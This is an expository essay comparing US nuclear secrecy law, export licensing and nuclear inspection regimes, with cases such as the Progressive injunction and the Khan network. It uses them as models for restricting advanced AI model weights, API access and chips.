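# Nuclear secrecy, chemical controls and encryption export rules as models for restricting AI

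## What can be restricted, and how states do it

States restrict dangerous knowledge and goods mainly by classifying information, licensing exports and inspecting industry under treaties. Since the 1940s, governments have used one or more of these tools on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, encryption and software for breaking into computers. Whether they can also work on advanced AI models became a practical question in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called the order unprecedented.

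### Classification, licensing and inspection

A government classifies information by declaring it a state secret. An official decides that disclosure would damage national security and marks the document, and then only people with clearance may see it. The duty of secrecy falls mainly on civil servants, soldiers and contractors who accepted it in return for access. A chemist who independently reaches a classified result in a private laboratory is ordinarily free to publish it. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations cited the executive order then in force, which barred officials from classifying private research that used no classified information unless the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it.

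US law makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where certain information is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Under another exception, the Patent Office must impose a secrecy order on an inventor if the head of a defence agency believes that publishing the patent application "would be detrimental to the national security". The committee counted 6,149 such orders at the end of 1958 and between 4,100 and 5,100 over the next two decades, and it found that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. Private inventors willing to give up ownership could avoid the risk by publishing without seeking a patent, so in practice the system constrained only people who wanted something from the state.

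What a state needs to restrict also depends on how much people can learn by examining the object itself. During the Second World War, a copper-based paint let US Navy ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. Previously, they had to dock about every six months. A Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it "within any reasonable time", but that the patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". By contrast, the Air Force classified the radar-absorbing tiles on the F-111 aircraft themselves, apparently because laboratory analysis could have revealed how they responded to radar. By June 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap that only a blast furnace could destroy. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September because disposal would have cost around $650,000 and the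 secret had aged.

Under export licensing, an owner needs the government's permission to send an item abroad, but keeps the item and can usually sell it at home. Licensing does not make the item secret. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, while the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license nuclear technology and equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles most dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. It applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose legal basis is now the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In an overview for Congress, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, Fergusson and Kerr (2021) describe balancing security against exporters' competitiveness as a problem that has occupied Congress and the executive for decades.

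Under an inspection treaty, states agree to give up or limit some activity. Each government declares its relevant plants and stocks and admits inspectors from an international body, who compare the declarations with what they find. Governments also pass laws requiring their companies to report and to admit inspectors. Inspection suits activities that need a recognisable plant or a traceable raw material, but it does much less to restrict ideas.

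### Lists, catch-alls and exclusions

Much of the American debate about restricting AI models is about the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover nearly everything inside the United States, nearly everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with US components or know-how. They apply to goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

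Export rules can cover an item without requiring a licence for it. An exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry and the destination determine whether the exporter must apply for a licence. Items that fit no entry are labelled EAR99 and usually don't need one. BIS can put a new item in a temporary series of entries, numbered 0Y521, while it decides on a permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use this series for AI models once it has settled on technical thresholds.

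Exporters can predict what a list covers, but officials can only list items they have thought of. Catch-all controls fill this gap by restricting exports based on how an item will be used. Under one such rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), an exporter needed a licence for any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, listed or not, if the exporter knew it would go into making or using chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Similar rules cover nuclear and missile programmes and, for some countries, military intelligence.

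The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also supply the knowledge itself by sending a single company what exporters call an is-informed letter, which notifies it that named exports need a licence. Under BIS rules, even a shipment already in transit may go no further until the exporter has a licence. These letters work quickly, but other companies may never learn what the rule is. That fits poorly with Congress's statement of policy in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, which says that effective controls require "a clear understanding both inside and outside" the government of which items they cover.

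US law can treat sharing information within the country as an export. If a US company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in Texas, this counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. The rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. Handing over a password can require a licence if the person doing so knows that this will release controlled material without authorisation.

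Published information falls outside the EAR almost entirely. Under the current *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology and software count as published once they are available to the public without limits on passing them on. This can happen through a library, an open conference or a public website. Submitting a manuscript to a journal also qualifies, even if the editors are foreign. Fundamental research, university courses and published patents have separate exclusions.

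Two kinds of file stay controlled even after publication: encryption software, unless it meets extra conditions, and files ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make certain firearms. Encryption source code printed in a book is outside the rules, but the same code in electronic form must first meet the extra conditions. Both exceptions reflect concern about files that a machine can act on directly, a description that also fits a trained AI model. As of August 2026, the section contained no such exception for models.

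A licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out a four-part test for this problem, known as foreign availability. The item must be available in fact to the country concerned, from a source outside US jurisdiction, in sufficient quantity to defeat the control, and at comparable quality. If the Commerce Secretary finds all four, the national security control should be removed, unless the President overrides the finding. A President who does so must negotiate with the supplying governments to end that availability. The procedure is dated, with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania still on its list of "controlled countries", and it exempts encryption items transferred from the munitions list from mandatory review.

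The thinking behind the test dates from after the Second World War. According to the National Academies, the United States recognised then that controls on goods freely available elsewhere would not work, and in 1949 it and its allies set up a joint committee, COCOM, to run an embargo together. Congress took the same view in 2018, stating that export controls work best when several countries apply them and that one country's controls on widely available items are generally less effective.

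Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two grounds for restricting an AI model. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government acts only if the model materially adds to what an adversary can already get. Under a capability-based approach, it can act whenever the model has a dangerous ability. The incremental approach is close to the foreign availability test, and it requires officials to know what every rival model can do. The capability-based approach is easier to administer but could catch nearly every advanced model. Hoefer still thinks critics underrate it, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Timing is a further problem for the incremental approach, because the Commerce Secretary has four months to decide a company's claim of foreign availability, and a new AI model could change the answer in that time.

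### What there is to restrict in an AI model

"Restricting a model" can mean restricting the file, the service, some of the answers or the hardware.

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge and can train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The weights alone do not disclose the training data or the methods used to produce them, but a thief can use the model without knowing either. Each copy is as good as the original, and no developer or government can recall a copied file, so a control on weights has to work before the first copy gets out.

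Some developers publish their weights, creating open-weight models that anyone can download. If the developer also places no limits on redistributing the file, the published-information exclusion appears to put the model outside the EAR. When BIS wrote a control on weights in January 2025, it excluded open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding noted at the time. BIS never enforced that control and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

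Most people who use the strongest models never have the weights. They use an application programming interface (API), a channel between programs that carries their text over the internet to the provider's machines and returns an answer. The provider can watch this traffic, refuse particular customers, or switch the service off for everyone, as Anthropic reported doing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Controls on access can therefore still work after a mistake, unlike controls on weights.

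It is less clear whether access counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat using software over the internet as an export when no technology or source code was transferred. Companies relied widely on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown. Hoefer points out that the rules suit transfers of an identifiable item. When a model replies to prompts in real time, the export might be the weights, the computation of an answer, or the ability itself.

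Users who lose access to a model keep the answers it has already given them. They may have used those answers for distillation, which means training another model on them. Distillation can transfer a good part of a model's ability without anyone copying its weights, but it requires many answers, so the provider has some chance of noticing the traffic.

A provider can also leave access open but restrict particular answers, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by filtering its inputs and outputs. This inconveniences ordinary users least, but it is the hardest restriction to enforce, because the model or filter must detect a dangerous request in whatever form the user gives it. Any answer that gets through is plain text, which the recipient can pass on.

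Chips are the most old-fashioned target. Training and running advanced models takes large numbers of specialised processors, which have to come out of a factory and go somewhere by truck or plane. A smuggled chip may be as hard to recover as a stolen file, but it remains one chip. The difficulty is that people can use chips from a distance. BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR|

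The Bureau of Industry and Security's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts the rental of computing power by controlling chip exports. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it learns that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China.

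### Four questions for every case

An analysis of any regime should start with exactly what it controlled and who had to comply. The law usually covers something narrower than "encryption" or "nuclear secrets", and the gaps explain much of what happened later. For example, a rule on model weights does not restrict API access, and a duty on government contractors does not bind a private inventor.

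Restricted technology can spread when spies steal it, employees change jobs, owners publish it, or foreign firms sell substitutes. Sometimes a second group works it out independently, and better security would not have stopped that because nothing leaked.

The third question is how long the regime delayed others, measured against its own stated aim. Even a single statute can have different aims. One aim in the policy section of the 2018 Act is to preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States, and a control can serve that aim while rivals advance, provided they stay behind. Another is to keep items from being used in weapons of mass destruction or acts of terrorism. For that aim, a delay of a few years may be useful, but a single failure can be disastrous.

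Finally, controls differ in whether enforcement acts on physical goods or on commercial interests. For enforcement, Congress listed monitoring, intelligence, investigation, penalties and the ability to "swiftly interdict" unapproved transfers. Customs officers can intercept a crate but rarely get the chance to intercept a file, so the state has to rely on other leverage, such as a company's wish to keep its government contracts or an inventor's wish for a patent.

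Restrictions usually succeed or fail only in part. The outline of a secret can get out while the details needed to use it stay secret. A control can fail against a large state and still stop a small group. The time between the first country acquiring a technology and the second doing so also doesn't measure how long a restriction delayed the second, because the second would have needed some unknown amount of time anyway.

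Failures also tend to leave more evidence than successes. A failure may be followed by a weapons test, a rival product or a court case, but a buyer who gave up or an engineer who never found the missing step leaves no trace. Undetected theft leaves none either, so the record can make a regime look better or worse than it is. Trade data have been little help. The National Academies found that the categories of the US control list did not match those in the export statistics, and considered such a match essential to any quantitative analysis. They also found that Commerce officials had received little encouragement and few resources to study the controls' effects. Most estimates of how many years of delay the controls caused are therefore informed guesses, some by people with a stake in the answer.

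## US nuclear secrecy law and the born-secret rule

### Secrecy before there was a law

American nuclear secrecy began as a private arrangement among physicists. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries realised that a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, began asking colleagues to hold back results that could help Germany. The effort stalled that year, partly because the Americans disagreed. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, an admiral suggested in April 1940 that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing papers on fission before publication. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers under their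 original dates, so authors kept credit for being first.

One withheld result showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This may be the clearest case of nuclear secrecy delaying a rival, although no law required the secrecy.

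The halt in publication also drew Soviet attention to fission research. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading scientists in the field had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and wrote to Stalin urging work on a uranium bomb. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, Igor Kurchatov agreed to head a Soviet bomb project that October.

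The US Army's Manhattan Project took over American nuclear work in 1942. It required security clearances and had a strict rule that people should learn only what their own task required. Barely twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of the project. Staff also had to sign over their inventions in the field to the government.

### What Congress made secret

Senator Brien McMahon's first atomic energy bill, in December 1945, would have let basic science circulate freely and restricted only "related technical information". His committee dropped that distinction because nobody could find a workable line between the two. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada early in 1946 pushed senators further towards control. The Secretary of War also told them that the Espionage Act did not cover military information that private persons discovered themselves.

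The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb or reactor), and using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian body, had judged safe to publish. When Congress replaced the Act in 1954, it added weapon design to the definition by name but otherwise barely changed it, and the 1954 definition is still law.

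The definition depends on subject matter alone. An idea that falls within it is Restricted Data as soon as someone has it, even if no official knows about it, and officials can only remove it from the category. They came to call such information "born classified" or "born secret", although neither phrase appears in the Act. According to Quist, the reasoning is that a new discovery might matter so much to national security that it needs to be controlled before anyone has had time to assess it.

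In their 1946 report, the senators who wrote the rule described the secrets as largely "secrets of nature" that other nations "can and will discover", and the protection as temporary and weakening daily. By their own account, they meant the law to give American research time to move ahead.

The Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, all secret until someone reviewed them, and took more than a year to release any substantial number. In August 1948 it declassified whole fields at once, including mathematics, instruments and much of physics and biology, but unclassified work on uranium, plutonium and reactors remained effectively impossible. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release only what would not "adversely affect" security. The 1954 Act changed the test to "undue risk", which let officials weigh a small danger against the benefits of publication. It also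 created a category called Formerly Restricted Data for information on the military use of weapons. Despite its name, this information is still secret, but soldiers can see it with an ordinary military clearance.

The Commission's director of classification told Congress in 1953 that the agency had to release at least as much reactor data as other nations had published, because withholding what was already public abroad was pointless. This reasoning is close to the foreign availability test in export law. A panel advising Congress went further in 1956, recommending that the born-secret rule apply only to weapons, but the Commission resisted. A patent lawyer testified the next year that outsiders did not dare publish original ideas about reactors, because only the declassification staff knew for certain what was still secret.

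In 1998 the Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's secrecy powers, issued rules under which officials are to declassify information when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The rules also let the department classify new findings in subjects it had already declassified, provided the findings had not spread widely. Quist questions whether the Act allows officials the discretion that the first rule gives them.

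### What the Act punishes

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for anyone who passes on such data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Until 1969 the maximum was death. For someone without that intent who had "reason to believe" the data would be used that way, the maximum is ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

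A separate offence, in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, applies to current and former federal employees, soldiers, contractors and licensees. It is much easier to prove, because prosecutors need only show that the person knowingly gave the data to someone not authorised to receive it and had reason to believe it was Restricted Data. The penalty is also lighter, a fine now capped at $12,500.

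The Attorney General can also ask a court to forbid a disclosure before it happens. An order that blocks publication in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts have long presumed unconstitutional. Without such an order, the government has little power over a private author who is still writing. Energy Department witnesses acknowledged in 1980 that the Act does not forbid private citizens to possess Restricted Data or require them to submit their work for clearance.

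### Private research

For more than a decade the Commission avoided the question of whether the rule bound people with no connection to the government. It confined secret research to its own contracts, which imposed its security rules, and from 1955 it gave companies permits to see some secret reactor data on similar terms. The Attorney General had advised in 1947 that Congress probably meant to cover private work too. He suggested amending the Act to remove the doubt, perhaps by adding "whatever the source or origin", but Congress never made such a change.

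The doubt became a practical problem in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. Centrifuge plants might be cheap, small and easy to hide. But private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent work, so keeping American firms out would have left the market to foreign companies. The Commission extended its permit rules to centrifuge companies, whether or not they wanted government data.

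By 1963 the Commission's staff thought this was not enough, and they drafted a regulation requiring people to get a permit before passing on Restricted Data from private work. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, traced the attempt through the Commission's files for the House committee. A Justice Department lawyer, Wayne Barrett, objected that Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to take such a drastic step, and that several of the relevant sections seemed to concern only contractors and licensees. The Commission's lawyer admitted that the objection had "substantial merit", but answered that Congress in 1946 had been preoccupied with protecting the secret of the bomb and that one had to read the whole Act in that light.

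The Justice Department eventually accepted a version of the rule without criminal penalties, but the New York City Bar Association still found its legal basis "fragile" and the rule unconstitutional. The commissioners shelved the rule in 1969. Later that year KMS Industries, a Michigan company, told the Commission about laser fusion research with possible applications in hydrogen bomb design. The Commission returned to its 1950s practice of negotiating contracts that provided no funding but gave it a legal basis for secrecy.

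Private parties mostly complied with officials' requests. In March 1950 the Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe in *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies with permits for centrifuge research to stop the work, and they did.

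The government has rarely applied the rule formally to private inventions. Since 1998 the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy has had to make each decision to do so personally and in writing. The first decision under that procedure, on 26 June 2001, concerned SILEX, an Australian company's process for enriching uranium with lasers. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, once called SILEX the only such case, then published a correction. The head of the department's classification office remembered at least one other, involving a different laser enrichment method. A former head recalled that the government had also treated some of KMS's fusion technology as classified in the early 1970s. The Commission also sought out such work. In 1972 it published a notice telling anyone who had demonstrated a way of separating isotopes to report it and receive guidance on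 secrecy.

### The Progressive case

Every time the government has gone to court to enforce the rule against private parties, the case has been about journalism. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He had pieced it together from published material and interviews with scientists and officials, and the government never argued that he had seen a classified document. On 27 February the managing editor sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical accuracy.

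The department replied on 1 March that the article contained Restricted Data, and the next day officials offered to help rewrite the secret portions. The magazine announced on 7 March that it would publish unless a court stopped it. Two days later a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication.

The government conceded that some of Morland's facts were already public, but argued that a combination of facts can itself be secret. It said Morland had selected and connected the right facts to set out concepts that nobody had published together before. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, swore that the design in Morland's article was not in the public literature. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same information. It cited a 1945 appeal ruling in favour of a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry from magazines,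 trade catalogues and conversations, and sent them to Germany.

Warren sided with the government in his opinion of 26 March in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country to "by-pass blind alleys". He cited the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an essential step out of their equation for a chain reaction. Although the step seems elementary now, no nuclear physicist noticed the omission for about a year.

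Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which others could repair later, but wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war.

The main obstacle to this reasoning was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case on three grounds. The Pentagon Papers were historical, while Morland's article was technical. The government had given no convincing reason in 1971 why publication would harm national security, beyond possible embarrassment. A specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covered Morland's subject. Warren also held that "communicates" in the Act included publishing in a magazine.

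Warren's treatment of the harm is less convincing. Two justices in 1971 had asked for proof that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren formally found that publication "will result" in such damage, but he wrote in his opinion only that the article "could possibly" help some country move faster towards a weapon that would still take a great deal of time and industrial capacity to build. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams told Congress that it was unconstitutional to stop a publication without proof of the harm.

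Warren also did little to analyze the statute's mental element. The magazine's editor had sworn that he was convinced publication would benefit the country. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, which applies the case to AI models, observes that Warren seems to have inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the information. On that reading, the requirement protects almost no one who publishes dangerous information in good faith.

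Before issuing the injunction, Warren gave both sides until two o'clock that afternoon to accept a panel of mediators. The magazine's lawyer answered that its press freedom was not negotiable, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). As far as Warren knew, the injunction was the first prior restraint of its kind in American history.

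The injunction against *The Progressive* held for less than six months. In late August Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, sent an 18-page letter containing much the same information as the magazine's article to three members of Congress and several newspapers. Officials tried to warn every recipient. On 15 September they obtained a court order against a student-oriented paper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not on their list of recipients, printed it.

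The Justice Department abandoned both cases on 17 September. On 1 October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine published Morland's article in November. In a settlement a year later, the government said it would not prosecute anyone, and the magazine was left with about $250,000 in legal costs.

So no appeal court has decided whether the Act covers people who never had access to government secrets, or whether a combination of public facts can be Restricted Data. It is also unsettled whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, permits an injunction in such a case. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, maintains that Warren's opinion is still a precedent for later decisions on classification. The House committee called the opinion's value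 as precedent unclear, which seems the safer view because it was one trial judge's preliminary ruling and other courts are free to disagree with it.

The lawsuit also did some of the damage it was meant to prevent, because it officially confirmed that Morland had guessed right. Department rules forbade government weapons experts to confirm or deny the accuracy of articles on weapon design. Yet the Secretary of Defense swore in a public affidavit that Morland's article correctly described, in general, the basic principles of a hydrogen bomb. Several physicists at government laboratories told the committee that this was a serious breach of security.

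### Spies, mistakes and students

The most damaging leaks came before the Act, from people inside the weapons program. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1944 as part of a British team and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist there, also passed on information. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, and Fuchs confessed a few months later. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. A born-secret rule would have added little protection, because these men already had a duty of secrecy and knew they were breaking it.

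Officials also released secrets by mistake. Representative Paul McCloskey, in views that the House committee printed with its report, described how Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, found a document on weapon design in the public library at Los Alamos in May 1978. Rotow wrote a paper about it, which the Energy Department classified. A year later he went back and found another sensitive document, which the government had declassified in error.

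In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards, and he described himself as a below-average physics student to make the point. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his paper and made it illegal to distribute. The episode shows how far a student could get with public sources, but nobody built the device, so it is not known whether it would have worked. The case fits with the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which the government had young physicists try to design a bomb without access to secrets.

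### Contracts, clearances and delay

The rule may have survived so long because officials seldom had to rely on it. Nearly everyone who knew important nuclear secrets held a clearance and did government-funded work, and could lose both. The Commission's own conduct supports this explanation, since it spent more than five years trying to write a rule for private research before giving up and going back to relying on contracts. The centrifuge companies that stopped work on request held Commission permits and had reason to want its goodwill. *Scientific American* is a partial exception because it complied despite having less to lose. Hansen and *The Progressive*, who had no clearance or contract, did not comply.

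Scientists at government laboratories faced considerable pressure even when the law was doubtful. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, came under internal investigation after he gave affidavits in the Progressive case. Four scientists at Argonne, another government laboratory, wrote to a senator alleging that officials were misusing secrecy. The Energy Department classified their letter and released it only the day before a congressional hearing, although a national publication had already printed it in full. According to McCloskey, officials from the Justice Department and the FBI saw little chance of convicting private citizens under the Act. He asked the department's deputy general counsel whether the threat of the law was a better weapon than the law itself, and the lawyer replied that this "may very well be true".

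The department defended the rule, telling the committee in 1980 that the concept was as vital as it had been after the Second World War, because more countries and terrorist groups might now acquire nuclear weapons. It also counted the Progressive case as a success, since two courts had issued the orders it wanted. Those orders delayed publication by about six months.

It is much harder to establish whether secrecy delayed the weapons themselves. Warren noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, but most other countries were not trying to build one. Among those that built one, the United States took seven years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, France took eight, and China took less than three. The French case fits Warren's argument about blind alleys. But China was much poorer and faced the same American secrecy, so money, talent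 and political priority must explain a good part of the difference.

The claim about small groups is even weaker. If a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry, as Warren accepted, then a terrorist group could not make one even if it knew the principles. Secrecy probably did more to protect the practical details of manufacture, which are harder to reconstruct from a library, but government laboratories and contractors held those details. Beyond protecting them, governments had already turned to controlling materials. The House committee read the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as an admission that the know-how for atomic bombs was effectively public. Under the treaty, inspectors would track uranium and plutonium instead.

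## Controls on nuclear materials and equipment

### A bomb design from public sources

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified information. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what a few capable people with no weapons background could do with such information. The "Nth country" was whichever state might next build a bomb.

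The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that presses for the release of government records, has published what the Energy Department will disclose about the project. The project began with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their goal was to design a weapon that would give a small country significant influence in foreign affairs, even if it had only a few. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's reaction in person might have shown them they were on the right track. They also needed security clearances, since any design they produced would be Restricted Data from the start.

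Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. According to Dobson, James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's records, later told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its force would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

Nobody built the bomb that the physicists designed, and its "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical. They assumed that their imaginary country had a reactor, processing plants, explosives factories and workshops. An appendix to their report identified plutonium production as the main expense, with estimates of about $60 million for the reactor and plants and another $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how hard it is to design a bomb, but very little about how hard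 it is to make one. Even the design result may not generalise, since Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without real tests. The Energy Department still withholds the list of public works they read.

### Counting the material

A bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing it the most difficult step. A country can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Both routes need specialised plants, but many of these plants also serve civilian nuclear power. Governments that wanted to sell or use nuclear power could not ban them, so they settled for inspection.

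The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, inspects countries' nuclear material and plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, every member without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's "safeguards" on all its nuclear material. Inspectors check each government's accounts and plant designs against what they find, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. The agency cannot force its way in, but if the figures do not match or a government refuses access, its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

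For two decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme while passing inspections at its declared sites. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had the protocol, according to the IAEA.

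Even so, the agency can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, its strongest assurance, for fewer than half of these states. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) put the number at 75 for 2025, with evaluations still under way for another 63. Elsewhere, inspectors can usually vouch only for the material the government has declared.

### The suppliers' list

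In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

The main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common guidelines with a "trigger list" of nuclear materials, reactors and equipment made specially for enrichment or for extracting plutonium. An exporting government may approve an order for anything on the list only if the IAEA will safeguard the item and the material it handles. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group added a second list for dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. It also began requiring buyers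 of trigger-list items to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty, inspectors or penalties. Each member carries out the guidelines through its own export licences, and the members can make exceptions. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the requirement to put all its facilities under safeguards, even though they had first met because of India's nuclear test.

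### From Almelo to the BBC China

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how a determined buyer could get around these controls. He worked for a Dutch engineering firm under contract to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriched uranium with gas centrifuges at Almelo in the Netherlands. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Khan got access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied plans and a good idea of which European companies made the parts.

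The United States could do little about this through its own secrecy rules. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) that people outside America had made all the key advances in centrifuges by the time it tightened those rules in 1960. West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their work too, but Khan had access to it from the inside. Export licensing didn't stop him either, because he never applied for a licence. That left Dutch security to stop him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. If so, intelligence officers spotted the problem early but misjudged how far it would go.

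Pakistan then needed equipment. Its agents, some working from embassies, bought components from Western firms. They often didn't need a licence, because the control lists covered complete centrifuges but omitted many of the parts. In 1978 a British company sold Pakistan inverters, which control the speed of electric motors. Britain restricted inverters only after the sale came to light. Tighter controls on one technology may also have made another more attractive. *Tracking the technology* suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment because American pressure had discouraged other countries from helping it extract plutonium.

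From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. For Libya it had parts made in Malaysia and shipped through trading companies in Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Malaysian manufacturer said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysia then had no export law requiring it to check. Because of a theft from one Dutch plant, centrifuge technology was now available from a source that the original supplier countries could not control through licensing.

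American and British intelligence services had informants in the network by then. In October 2003 they tracked a cargo bound for Libya on the BBC China, a German-owned ship. Its owner diverted it to Taranto in Italy at the German government's request, and officials there removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. It had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure probably hastened a decision it was already considering. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him. Two months later, at least sixteen years after the first sales to Iran, the Security Council ordered every country to adopt export controls on such goods.

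### Iran shuts out the inspectors

Iran's nuclear programme later became the hardest test of safeguards. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops where it makes centrifuge parts, though they could still visit its enrichment plants. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%.

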